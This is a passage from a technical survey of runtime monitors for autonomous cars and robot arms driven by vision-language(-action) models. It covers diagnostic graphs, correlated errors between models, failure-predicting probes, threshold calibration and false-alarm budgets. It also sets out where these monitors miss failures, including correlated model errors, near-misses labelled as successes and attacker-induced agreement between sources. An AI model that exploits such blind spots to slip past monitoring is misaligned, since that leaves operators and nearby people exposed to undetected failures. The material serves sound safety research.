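Antonante and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee for any of the algorithms. With probability 1 − *δ*, the expected number of mistakes per check is at most the average on *W* labelled samples plus *N*√(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*W*)). For the 16 failure modes in this system (*N* = 16) and 95% confidence, bringing the added term below half a mistake takes about 1,900 independent samples, but samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in the same scenario are far from independent.

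In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar both missed it, so every test passed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. If the car had taken this to mean the road was clear, it could have accelerated towards the deer. The researchers suggest adding a test that keeps track of the obstacle over time, since a deer that leaves one sensor's view is probably still nearby.

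They repeated the scenario ten times in different light and weather. The monitor raised no false alarms, and its warning came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision. Ten runs are too few to exclude a false-alarm rate as high as one run in four.

### Deciding whether the fault matters

The 2022 method leaves the response to the designer. Stopping after every detected fault would be impractical, according to Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, because perception faults are too frequent. Their follow-up uses the identified fault to construct other scenes that might be the real one. If the camera missed an obstacle that the radar saw, for example, the new scene includes it. The software then predicts how everyone will move and estimates

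P(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*),

where *A* is the danger to the car's planned path in the scene it perceives, *B* is the danger in the alternative scene, and *θ* is the highest acceptable level. A missed car in the far lane of a divided road hardly changes this probability, while one in the car's path raises it sharply. On 100 simulated fault scenarios, the method had twice the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false alarms, of the best alternative. It assumes that at least one module perceived the obstacle correctly, so it could not have helped while the deer was visible only to the camera and lidar.

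*Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a system on automated shuttles that records which components depend on which. When localisation fails, the system ignores the resulting errors in perception and reports the original cause. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not need redundant sensors. The software predicts how each possible fault would affect the results of a set of reliability tests, then moves the robot so that the predictions differ as much as possible. In a demonstration, a space robot turned to distinguish a damaged camera from a poor view. The method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time.

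### A health check for each camera

NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, a current product, checks for faults that are visible in a single camera's images. During installation, it records the normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour of each camera's images. In operation, it compares live images with this reference and monitors for blocked or fogged lenses, loss of focus, corrupted video and lost connections.

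The monitor sends a verdict of valid or invalid for each camera to another component, which passes it on for use in sensor fusion and later decisions. It treats every camera as invalid at start-up until a run of images has passed the checks. Later, it changes a verdict only if the new condition persists, which reduces false alarms but delays warnings. NVIDIA gives no false-alarm rate or maximum delay in its description. It tells users to record a new reference whenever a camera's mounting or scene changes, which suits fixed cameras better than cameras on a moving car.

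A valid verdict concerns only the image, and a model can still misread a perfect image. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used small probes to look inside two VLMs for evidence of an object and its colour, material or shape. They estimate that in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the model had the evidence needed for the right answer but failed to use it.

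Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the image that each question was about. The answer probabilities barely changed in 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. An unchanged answer may still be correct, but in six examples, three VLMs were wrong with over 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant object made almost no difference. The original images were clear, so a camera health check would not have detected a problem.

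### How often different models make the same mistake

A second VLM can serve as another source in a diagnostic graph, and a third would in principle make it possible to exclude a faulty source. This works only if the models' errors are sufficiently independent, which shared training data can prevent.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight families on questions about images. On the main benchmark, errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, where 1 would mean that the models failed on exactly the same questions. The 17 models were about as diverse as three independent ones. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, depending on the benchmark, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. This is the same case as the third row of the pedestrian table, with VLMs in place of sensors.

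Models from different companies also share errors. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, asked small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about 17,000 questions on everyday images. For each pair, both models failed on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If the two are equally accurate, each fails on about half of the questions the other gets wrong. In 71% to 76% of the shared failures, both models made the same type of mistake, such as miscounting. A separate small VLM could predict fairly well from the image and question alone whether each model would fail (AUROC about 0.8), which suggests that many errors come from the input.

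Better models may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate language models had more correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported a rate of 87% and found that a vote among 15 models was less accurate (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%).

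However, *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low error correlations between VLMs of different architectures on college-level questions. Wrong labels can also make errors look more correlated than they are, because two models that both answer correctly then appear to share an error. When people checked 100 apparent VLM failures for *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), they found only 45 clear model errors, and 37 cases where the label contradicted the image. An engineer would therefore have to measure the correlation on the robot's own task, with carefully checked labels.

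The correlation matters more than it may appear. Suppose two sources answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the road ahead is clear, and each is wrong in 1 of 100 cases. When both are wrong, they agree, so the monitor raises no alarm.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 cases |
| 0.05 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.53 (Bugaud's average between families) | about 1 in 190 |
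| 0.67 (Bugaud's average within a family) | about 1 in 150 |

At a correlation of 0.53, the second VLM roughly halves the rate of undetected errors, while an independent source would cut it a hundredfold. Bugaud measured the correlations on harder questions, where most models failed far more than 1% of the time, so the last two rows are only illustrations. They still show why one shouldn't multiply the error rates of two VLMs without measuring how often they fail together.

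Checking one part of a model's output against another has a similar weakness. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor for driving VLAs that compares the model's written reasoning with its planned path. The monitor can catch a model that writes "yield" but plans to drive on. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, though, the reasoning and the path may both fail to account for the pedestrian.

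### A second model or a different sensor

A sensor that works on a different physical principle avoids many of these shared errors. Darkness and glare degrade a camera but hardly affect radar, which has its own problems, such as false targets from reflected signals. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar but affects radar much less.

However, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists several faults that cross these boundaries. Dirt or condensation can cover any sensor's window, vibration can shift the sensors relative to each other, and a timing error can make the car combine readings from different moments. One fault can also lead to another, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture. The team has released software that inserts 94 kinds of faults into recorded camera, lidar and radar data. Engineers could use it to test a diagnostic graph,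 but it does not include how often such faults occur together on real roads.

Sensors that work on different physical principles can still miss the same object if the software interpreting their readings has the same gap. In the deer case, Apollo used a trained neural network for both camera and lidar, and both missed the animal, plausibly because neither network had learned to recognise deer. The radar could detect the deer without identifying it.

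*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a safety layer that checks for obstacles the learned perception system has missed. The layer can use the output of other learned functions, such as lane detection, and keep its guarantee, on the explicit condition that these functions are independent of the one whose failures it guards against.

Deliberate deception is another reason to look for independent sources, because it can make several sources agree on a false scene. Engineers also can't estimate its probability from the rate of accidental faults, since an attacker may look for the cases that the tests miss.

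Radar and lidar can detect an obstacle on a road that a VLM reports as empty, but they generally can't show whether a traffic light is green or a police officer is waving the car through. For such questions, the available check may be another VLM or a person. On videos of physical events, *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) found an average error overlap of 0.41 between models and 0.26 between models and people. A remote operator may therefore catch some mistakes that a second model would repeat, if the car can wait safely for an answer.

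## Robot arms: predicting failure from a model's internal activity

A VLA usually doesn't output a list of detected objects that a consistency test could compare with another sensor's. An engineer with access to the model can instead record its internal activity, the thousands of numbers the network computes between receiving an image and outputting a movement. Several monitors for robot arms feed these numbers to a probe, a small separate network that estimates how likely the robot is to fail its task.

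### One detector for many tasks

Most earlier failure detectors covered a single task. A VLA accepts new instructions in ordinary language, so nobody can collect failures for every instruction in advance. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one detector on several tasks and tested it on others. They had plotted the internal activity of π0-FAST, an openly available VLA, on a two-dimensional map and found that failed runs of different simulated tasks fell in the same region. In one run, the activity entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

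The detector uses the activity of the VLA's last layer, just before the model converts it into movements. One version scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The other is a recurrent network, which carries a memory of the run so far. Both learn from a single label per run, success or failure, so every moment of a failed run counts as an example of failure, including the opening seconds. Either version adds less than a millisecond to each step.

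Because normal scores change during a run, the alarm threshold changes too. Gu and colleagues use successful calibration runs to compute the average score *μ*ₜ at each time *t* and a margin *h*ₜ that is wider at times when scores vary more between those runs. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds *μ*ₜ + *h*ₜ. Conformal prediction sets the margins so that at most a share *α* of new successful runs should contain a false alarm. Calibrating on successes alone does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

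In simulation, the better version had an average AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Scores based on the VLA's action probabilities reached at most 0.62. The team also collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a real arm. On this real-arm data, the AUROC was 0.87 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new ones, perhaps because the real failures were too varied to share a pattern. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate exceeded *α* in three of the five test settings.

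Results like these are easy to inflate by accident. One of the simulators ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit. A detector that only measured elapsed time would therefore seem to detect failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this by scoring all runs of a task over the same length of time.

With one VLA in simulation, the detector flagged 40% of failures after the first step. An alarm that early probably reflects how difficult the scene or task is for the model, rather than a botched movement.

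### Training on the period before a failure

An alarm can prevent a failed grasp only if it comes before the gripper closes. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that a probe trained on whole failed runs mostly learns to recognize runs that have already gone wrong. They trained their own probe, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run up to the failure.

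This requires a failure time for every failed run. The team recorded 3,180 simulated episodes across 228 tasks, using two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They also recorded 399 runs of eight tabletop tasks on a real arm. A commercial VLM then marked the earliest moment in each failed run's video when the decisive mistake became apparent. If there was no clear mistake, it marked the point when a human operator would take over. The labels cost about one cent per failed episode.

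Each time the VLA computes new movements, the software averages the VLA's internal activity separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction. It joins the three averages into a list of 6,144 numbers and passes it to a recurrent network, which outputs a failure score and a probability for each of ten failure types. The probe is about 0.2% the size of the VLA and takes 0.12 milliseconds per step, while GR00T itself takes 54 milliseconds.

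To train the probe, the team labelled every step of a failed run up to the failure time as failure. They left out the later steps because labelling them as normal would contradict what they show. On LIBERO-X, the larger of the two simulated benchmarks, three other labelling schemes scored 24% to 50% lower on average. The worst of these included all the steps after the failure and labelled them as failure.

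Podolinsky and colleagues measure the share of failures flagged no later than the failure time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector scores 100. A score of 20 means that timely alarms in failed runs are no more common than false alarms in successful ones. The table compares VLA-TuG with both versions of SAFE on tasks held out from training:

| What was new | VLA-TuG | SAFE, recurrent version | SAFE, summed scores |
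|---|---|---|---|
| Task (simulation) | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| Combination of familiar elements (simulation) | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| Whole skill, such as stacking (simulation) | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Task (real arm) | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

VLA-TuG has a clear advantage only when the whole skill is new. On the real arm, no method scored much above 20 on new tasks. VLA-TuG had a small lead there, but the recurrent version of SAFE overtook it when the team moved every failure time one second later. On familiar tasks, VLA-TuG scored about 68 in LIBERO-X and 48 on the real arm.

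After an alarm, the system pauses the VLA, and another model or a fixed rule moves the arm before the VLA resumes. In one demonstration, the arm was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer, and a nudge to the left corrected it. Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often these corrections work. The predicted failure type could help choose a response. In simulation, the three types the probe ranked most likely included the right one in 56% to 60% of the flagged failures on new tasks, compared with about 40% for always naming the three most common types.

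### Certifying false alarms and early detection together

An operator also needs to know how many failures a monitor will catch in time. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate the alarm threshold with Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method that can control several error rates at once. The operator sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate, both per episode. For each of 181 candidate thresholds, the method assumes that the threshold fails to meet at least one of these limits. It accepts the threshold only if the calibration results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

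Suppose the targets are at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection, and the calibration set has 80 successful runs and 100 failed ones. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, about 16 of the 80 successful runs would contain an alarm, and a count of six or fewer would occur in only about 1 in 540 calibration sets. If the true early-detection rate were 35%, the monitor would catch 50 or more of the 100 failures in time in only about 1 in 690 sets. Both probabilities are below the limit of 1 in 400 for each test, so a threshold that gives six false alarms and 50 timely detections passes both. A threshold that gives seven false alarms fails, because a count of seven or fewer would occur in more than 1 in 400 sets.

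The limit is that strict because some bad thresholds would otherwise pass the test by luck. The method runs 40 searches from different starting points, each moving from lower to higher thresholds and stopping at the first one that fails the test. A search can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes by luck, so each search needs only one allowance for error. Dividing a total allowance of 10% among the 40 searches allows 0.25% for each. This gives at least 90% confidence, based on the calibration set, that every accepted threshold meets both targets. The system uses the accepted threshold that caught the most failures early, and abstains if there is none.

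The team repeated the whole procedure of training, calibration and testing 14 times on LIBERO-X with GR00T, using different divisions of the data. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every trial in which the method certified a threshold. The table shows the results on new tasks:

| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Trials certified | False-alarm target held | Early-detection target held |
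|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none certified | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified trials and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%. These percentages are rough because the trials included only ten different sets of new tasks. The certified rates are also modest, since an early-detection target of 35% allows 65% of failures to pass without a timely warning. Because the method bounds both rates, it gives a lower bound on the chance that an alarm is true if the operator knows how often the robot fails.

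For comparison, the team calibrated the same probe with ordinary conformal prediction. For false-alarm targets of 15% and above, this method met the target on new tasks in at most 21% of trials. Much of the difference arises because Learn-then-Test is more conservative. With a target of 20%, it produced false alarms in 10.4% of successful runs on familiar tasks, compared with 19.2% for conformal prediction. Its false-alarm rate could therefore nearly double on new tasks and still meet the target. Being more conservative also meant that it caught fewer failures early on new tasks, 37% compared with 62% for conformal prediction. The comparison also leaves out the trials in which Learn-then-Test abstained, which may have been the hardest.

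### What an abstention means

For false-alarm targets of 15% or more, the method abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 trials. The operator then knows before deployment that the calibration data do not support the requested rates. Ordinary conformal prediction would have returned a threshold in the same trials, and the operator might have discovered the missed failures only in use. An abstention is like a satellite receiver reporting that its position is unavailable, but the receiver updates that status from moment to moment, while an abstention rules out the monitor at those targets until someone improves the probe or collects more data.

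The method abstains more often when the operator sets stricter targets. For each false-alarm target, Podolinsky and colleagues report the highest early-detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the trials, so it would have abstained less often with a lower early-detection target.

An abstention can occur because the probe's scores for successful and failed runs overlap too much or because there are too few calibration runs, and it does not show which. More runs will not help in the first case. On the real arm, each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successes. Even if none of 14 successful runs contained an alarm, the test could not certify a false-alarm rate below about 35%.

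The formal guarantee does not cover new tasks because Learn-then-Test, like conformal prediction, assumes exchangeability. Familiar tasks meet this condition because the team shuffled those tasks' episodes before dividing them, but a new task can shift the scores by an unknown amount. At the 50% target, the false-alarm rate averaged 31% on familiar tasks and 59% on new ones.

A guarantee about new tasks would need each task to count as one example, much as each room did for Dixit and colleagues. Even then, it would not cover a robot that has to learn an entirely new skill.

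### Monitors that need different data

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) needs no examples of failure, which are expensive to collect and can be dangerous. It combines two measures of abnormal behaviour. The first is the distance between the VLA's current internal activity and its activity on its training data, scaled by how much the training data vary. The second is the disagreement between successive plans. Many VLAs plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. If the new plan keeps disagreeing with the remainder of the old one, something is probably going wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when either measure passes its threshold, and it adds only 1% to 2% to the VLA's computing time.

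On six real tasks with two VLAs, each measure worked well on some tasks, and the two combined were more consistent than either alone. But both measures can stay low when a VLA is wrong in a familiar and steady way. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot confidently stopping or ignoring its instruction. They say the method has no formal safety guarantee and that a robot working around people cannot rely on it alone.

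Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also use no failure data. They compare the movements a VLA plans with those planned by four slightly altered copies of it. On LIBERO scenes with the objects moved, disagreement between the plans separated failures from successes very well in one group of tasks (AUROC 0.96) and poorly in another (0.64). The copies come from the same trained model, so they may share its mistakes.

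In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) keep SAFE's design but change the data. They run the VLA again with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions, and use the new runs to both train and calibrate the monitor. The monitor then separated failures from successes better in all four combinations of VLA and setting that they tested. The added data can only prepare the monitor for changes that somebody thought to include, and they say it does not restore the formal guarantee.

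Their real-robot results with the VLA π0 also show that such detectors need much improvement before they are ready to supervise a robot. The F1 score, averaged over nine alarm settings, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. A rule that predicted failure every time would be useless in practice, since it would stop every run, but it would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the test runs failed.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) try to locate the moment when a run goes wrong. They first train a detector, without human labels, on signs such as frozen or erratic movements. People then mark where the failure starts in the runs the detector is least certain about, up to 15% of the training-task runs. On new tasks with π0, FailureSpot classified individual moments with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the better version of SAFE. It was no better than SAFE with OpenVLA, which plans only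 one movement at a time and so has no overlapping plans to compare.

Ma and colleagues consider it an error to label the normal opening of a failed run as failure, but Podolinsky and colleagues do so deliberately because they want the detector to forecast failures. Labels that begin at the mistake train a detector to recognise a failure in progress, which suits a robot that can safely stop and retry. Forecasting matters more when the first mistake could break something. When Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt FailureSpot from its description and scored it only on timely alarms, it got between 20 and 26 on new LIBERO-X tasks, close to what an uninformative detector would score.

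### Task failure as a stand-in for perception failure

All these monitors predict or detect task failure. A monitor for perception would sometimes have to give a different answer:

| | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception correct** | The arm puts the mug on the shelf | The arm grips a full mug too weakly and drops it |
| **Perception wrong** | The arm puts a knife on a plate without registering the hand beside it | The arm picks up soup instead of salad dressing |

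The knife is the serious case because a run counts as a success if the blade lands on the plate, even when it passes two centimetres from the hand.

A probe trained on task outcomes would learn to give such runs low scores, because its training data would label the near misses as normal behaviour. Calibration would then count any alarm in those runs as false. In the earlier example with 80 successful runs, a threshold could give at most six false alarms. If the blade had come close to a hand in ten of those runs, a probe that correctly flagged all ten would exceed that limit.

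The labels in these studies do little to expose the problem. Gu and colleagues marked failure times only in failed runs, though they note that successful runs may also show subtle signs of trouble. Ma and colleagues also marked the period of trouble in runs that went wrong but recovered and succeeded. But they define trouble as a lack of progress towards the task, so their labels would not cover the arm with the knife, which makes steady progress.

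The best reason to use task failure is that people can observe it. Anyone watching a video can usually tell whether the mushroom ended up on the plate. If a VLA doesn't report objects or distances, annotators can't directly label its perception as right or wrong. The exact time of a failure is less clear, for instance when an arm freezes and might still recover, but outcomes are easy to record by the thousands.

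Many perception errors also cause task failures. In the LIBERO-X runs of Podolinsky and colleagues, the most common type of failure, at 37%, was acting on the wrong object or control. Some of those may be misread instructions, but a task-failure monitor could catch them whatever the cause. On the real arm, the wrong object accounted for about 1% of failures and poor grasps for 57%. A check of object names and positions might have missed many of those grasps.

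Task failure is therefore a reasonable target for a monitor that protects the work, such as one that calls an operator before an arm spoils a batch of parts, but a poor target for one that protects people. The same probes and calibration could be used to protect people if the labels were different, for example if a run counted as failed whenever a separate sensor measured the arm too close to a person. Dangerous runs are rare and nobody should produce them with real people, so the examples would have to come from simulation or from staged trials with dummies. Until such a monitor exists, people near the arm need protection that does not depend on the VLA, such as a limit on force and speed or a sensor that stops the arm when someone reaches in.

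## OpenVLA with part of its view blocked: the cost of false alarms

A probe can detect the moments before a failure and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Mahato and Ren (2026), of New York University, report an example in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated LIBERO tasks, 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of the 100 episodes with normal camera images, and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of every image.

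They recorded OpenVLA's internal activity at each step and trained a simple probe on the episodes with the blocked view. The best of three versions had an AUROC of 0.972, which means that 97.2% of the time, the probe scores a random step from the last 15 before a failure higher than a random step from much earlier in a failed episode. Another monitor, which measured how much OpenVLA's actions changed when the image was slightly shifted, did no better than chance (0.496).

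Mahato and Ren then set an alarm threshold and counted alarms in episodes with normal images. The probe raised 3.32 separate alarms per episode, even though an alarm required two consecutive steps above the threshold and the monitor paused after each one. The published figures imply that an episode lasted about 380 steps, or 19 seconds at 20 steps a second, so the alarm went off about every six seconds.

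Some of those alarms may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 episodes even with normal images. The paper doesn't separate the alarms in successful episodes from the rest, so 3.32 is not strictly a false-alarm rate. The team also set the threshold using the same episodes in which it counted the alarms, and new episodes could produce more or fewer.

The AUROC may partly reflect the probe's having learned to recognise familiar scenes, because the training and test episodes shared their tasks, starting states and random seed. It fell to 0.689 when the team shifted the camera image instead of blocking it. It also depends on failure times that came from automatic rules nobody had checked by hand.

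### Why good ranking does not keep a monitor quiet

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how many steps an episode contains. In this test, both steps of each pair came from failed episodes, so the AUROC of 0.972 doesn't cover successful episodes.

Even if it did, false alarms would accumulate. Suppose the scores of ordinary steps and of steps near failure follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.972, a threshold that flags 80% of the steps near failure also flags about 3% of ordinary steps, or about 12 steps in a sound episode of 380.

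Mahato and Ren also report that, averaged over all detection rates, only about 35% of the steps the probe flagged were within 15 steps of a failure, even though every episode in that test failed. Steps near a failure are rare, so if the probe flags even a small share of the other steps, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones.

No threshold can make a monitor useful if its signal is unrelated to failure. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, monitored a learned controller for a simulated two-armed robot. A check on movement speed recorded an average of 37 violations per episode, but the number of violations predicted failure no better than chance (AUROC 0.52). The frequency of reversals in movement direction predicted failure much better (AUROC 0.91).

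### From a rate per check to alarms per hour

At 20 checks a second, a robot makes 72,000 checks an hour. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per check would give it an average of 0.72 false alarms an hour, or nearly six in an eight-hour shift. An operator watching 50 such robots would get 36 an hour. To average one false alarm every 1,000 hours, a robot would need a rate of 1 in 72 million per check.

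These are averages, and high scores tend to cluster because successive checks are correlated. If the score stays above the threshold for a full second each time it crosses, the 0.72 high checks an hour come in groups of 20, and the operator gets one group about every 28 hours. The software determines whether each group counts as one alarm or 20. A lasting cause, such as low sun in the camera, could keep the alarm on for an entire afternoon, with no alarms for the rest of the month.

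Mahato and Ren's numbers show the same clustering. About 19 steps per episode, 5% of those with normal images, exceeded their threshold. If those steps had been scattered at random, two in a row would have been uncommon, and the monitor would have raised about 0.9 alarms per episode instead of 3.32.

One way to avoid the conversion is to limit the probability of a false alarm over a whole run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a running product that starts at 1. At each check, the monitor multiplies it by a factor that is large when the evidence is suspicious but averages at most 1 while nothing is wrong, whatever happened earlier. If the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm in a sound run is at most 1%, however many checks there are. The checks don't have to be independent, but somebody has to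 establish that the factors average at most 1 while nothing is wrong. If monitoring restarts after each alarm, the rate of repeated alarms needs a separate limit, as *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose 2% of a robot's runs fail, and its monitor catches 80% of the failures but also raises an alarm in 10% of the successful runs. In 1,000 runs, that gives 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% of the alarms are true.

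In general, if a share *π* of runs fail, the monitor detects a share *D* of the failures and the false-alarm rate per run is *F*, then

share of true alarms = *πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

In the example, *F* would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6% for half of the alarms to be true.

Podolinsky and colleagues put the error rates they had certified for their probe, VLA-TuG, into this formula and got lower bounds of 58% to 71% on the share of alarms that were true, depending on the targets.

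Those bounds depend heavily on how common failure is. About 58% of the runs in the calibration sets were failures, which is far more than anyone would accept from a working robot. The table recalculates three of the bounds for lower failure rates:

| Certified targets (false alarms / early detection) | 58% of runs fail | 10% fail | 2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 15% | 58% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% / 35% | 71% | 16% | 3% |
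| 50% / 65% | 64% | 13% | 3% |

In the first row, the bound equals the failure rate, so the guarantee would hold even if the alarms were unrelated to failures. The share of alarms that were true was higher than the bound in most trials. On new tasks, it met the bound in 70% to 100% of the certified trials, depending on the targets. Some trials missed the bound because failures were less common in the new tasks than in the calibration set.

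### How people respond to frequent alarms

Hospitals have long had this problem. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and intensive-care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day. Staff took measurably longer to respond to real events. Computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them. Analysts learned to ignore whole classes of alerts that usually had a harmless local explanation.

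The monitor in the 2% example, with 86% of its alarms false, would fall within the hospital range. Robot operators may behave differently from nurses, but relying on that would be unwise. Ignoring the monitor is also fairly rational, since any given alarm is probably false. If operators do ignore it, the whole system's missed-detection rate includes the real alarms they dismissed, so a more sensitive threshold can make the system less safe.

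*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats persistent nuisance alarms as a defect in the monitor. It recommends reporting the number of false alarms over a stated amount of operation, along with missed detections, warning time and the time taken to complete the response.

### A budget for interruptions

Aviation limits false alarms in advance through its continuity requirement. An LPV-200 approach is allowed a chance of interruption of 8 in a million per 15 seconds, or about one interruption in 520 hours of approaches, and this covers real faults as well as false alarms. The robot with 0.72 false alarms an hour would have 375 times the allowed rate. Designers of satellite receivers set the alarm threshold to fit this allowance, whereas Mahato and Ren set theirs at the 95th percentile of the scores.

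A robot's false-alarm allowance need not be as strict, because pausing over a table is much less disruptive than breaking off a landing. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false alarms a simulated arm could tolerate if every alarm stopped it and made it start again. It treats one reset as equivalent to ten typical successful runs. For a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, stopping a doomed run at its first step saved the equivalent of about 0.23 resets, while a false alarm wasted 1.1 to 1.3. There were also about six sound runs for every failed one. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would therefore waste more time than it saved if it raised false alarms in more than about 3% of sound runs. For π0.5, which failed less often, the limit was just over 2%.

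Real detectors must raise fewer false alarms to be worth using, because they miss some failures and catch others late. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made no progress for a while. To do more good than harm, it needed a false-alarm rate below 1.0% per run with the OpenVLA version and below 0.45% with π0.5. The team had tuned it for 5%, and on new runs the rate was about 7% with both. No monitor they tested on these two models was shown to be better than never intervening, although most scored well on the usual measures of detection and timing.

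Every failure in that study was a run that reached the time limit, so an alarm could only save time. If a failure can break a machine or injure someone, the same reasoning supports accepting many more false alarms.

### Waiting, checking again and responding mildly

The simplest remedy is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only if the evidence lasts. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that adding up scores over a short window greatly reduced false alarms compared with judging each step alone, and delayed detection only slightly. Gupta's software includes a rule that keeps a running total. At a setting of 5%, each suspicious check adds 0.95 to the total and each ordinary check subtracts 0.05, down to a minimum of zero. Nineteen ordinary checks therefore cancel an isolated suspicious one, while several suspicious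 checks close together raise the alarm.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, required three consecutive frames above the threshold before raising an alarm. Their monitors for OpenVLA raised false alarms in 2% to 9% of successful episodes, far fewer than Mahato and Ren's results would suggest is possible. But the alarms typically came 10 to 28 steps after the failure had begun. Waiting for three frames explains little of that delay. The monitors were trained on steps after each failure began, so they were built to recognise failures already under way rather than forecast them.

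Waiting delays a monitor's response and can make it miss brief dangers. In a quarter of a second, an arm moving at one metre a second travels 25 centimetres. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of robot arms, excludes incidental touches by ignoring forbidden contacts that last no more than 20 frames. That is sensible for a gripper brushing against a bowl but not for a blade touching a hand. Persistence rules also don't prevent false alarms with a lasting cause, like the low sun.

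A second check before stopping can filter out more false alarms, but it misses more failures. Römer and colleagues combined a test for unfamiliar camera images with a test for uncertain actions. The table shows averages over five tasks with the same type of threshold:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of detection, as a share of the longest run |
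|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests must agree | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either test is enough | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The second check can also be a question to a person. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that looks after older adults at home. If it detects someone lying down or with their eyes closed, it gives them 60 seconds to say "okay" or press a button before it enters emergency mode. Once they respond, the robot ignores that condition until it clears, so a long rest leads to one question instead of dozens. But someone who is asleep may not respond, which causes a false emergency, and someone who has collapsed may wait a minute longer for help.

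The third remedy is a milder response to alarms, such as slowing down or backing away before stopping altogether. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the full reset with a short script in which the arm paused, released any object it was holding, pulled back and tried again. This cut the extra cost of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, with no change to the monitors. In 34 of 66 failures with the OpenVLA version, the arm at some point had a reasonable chance of succeeding by either carrying on or using the script. If it could only carry on, the number fell to 14.

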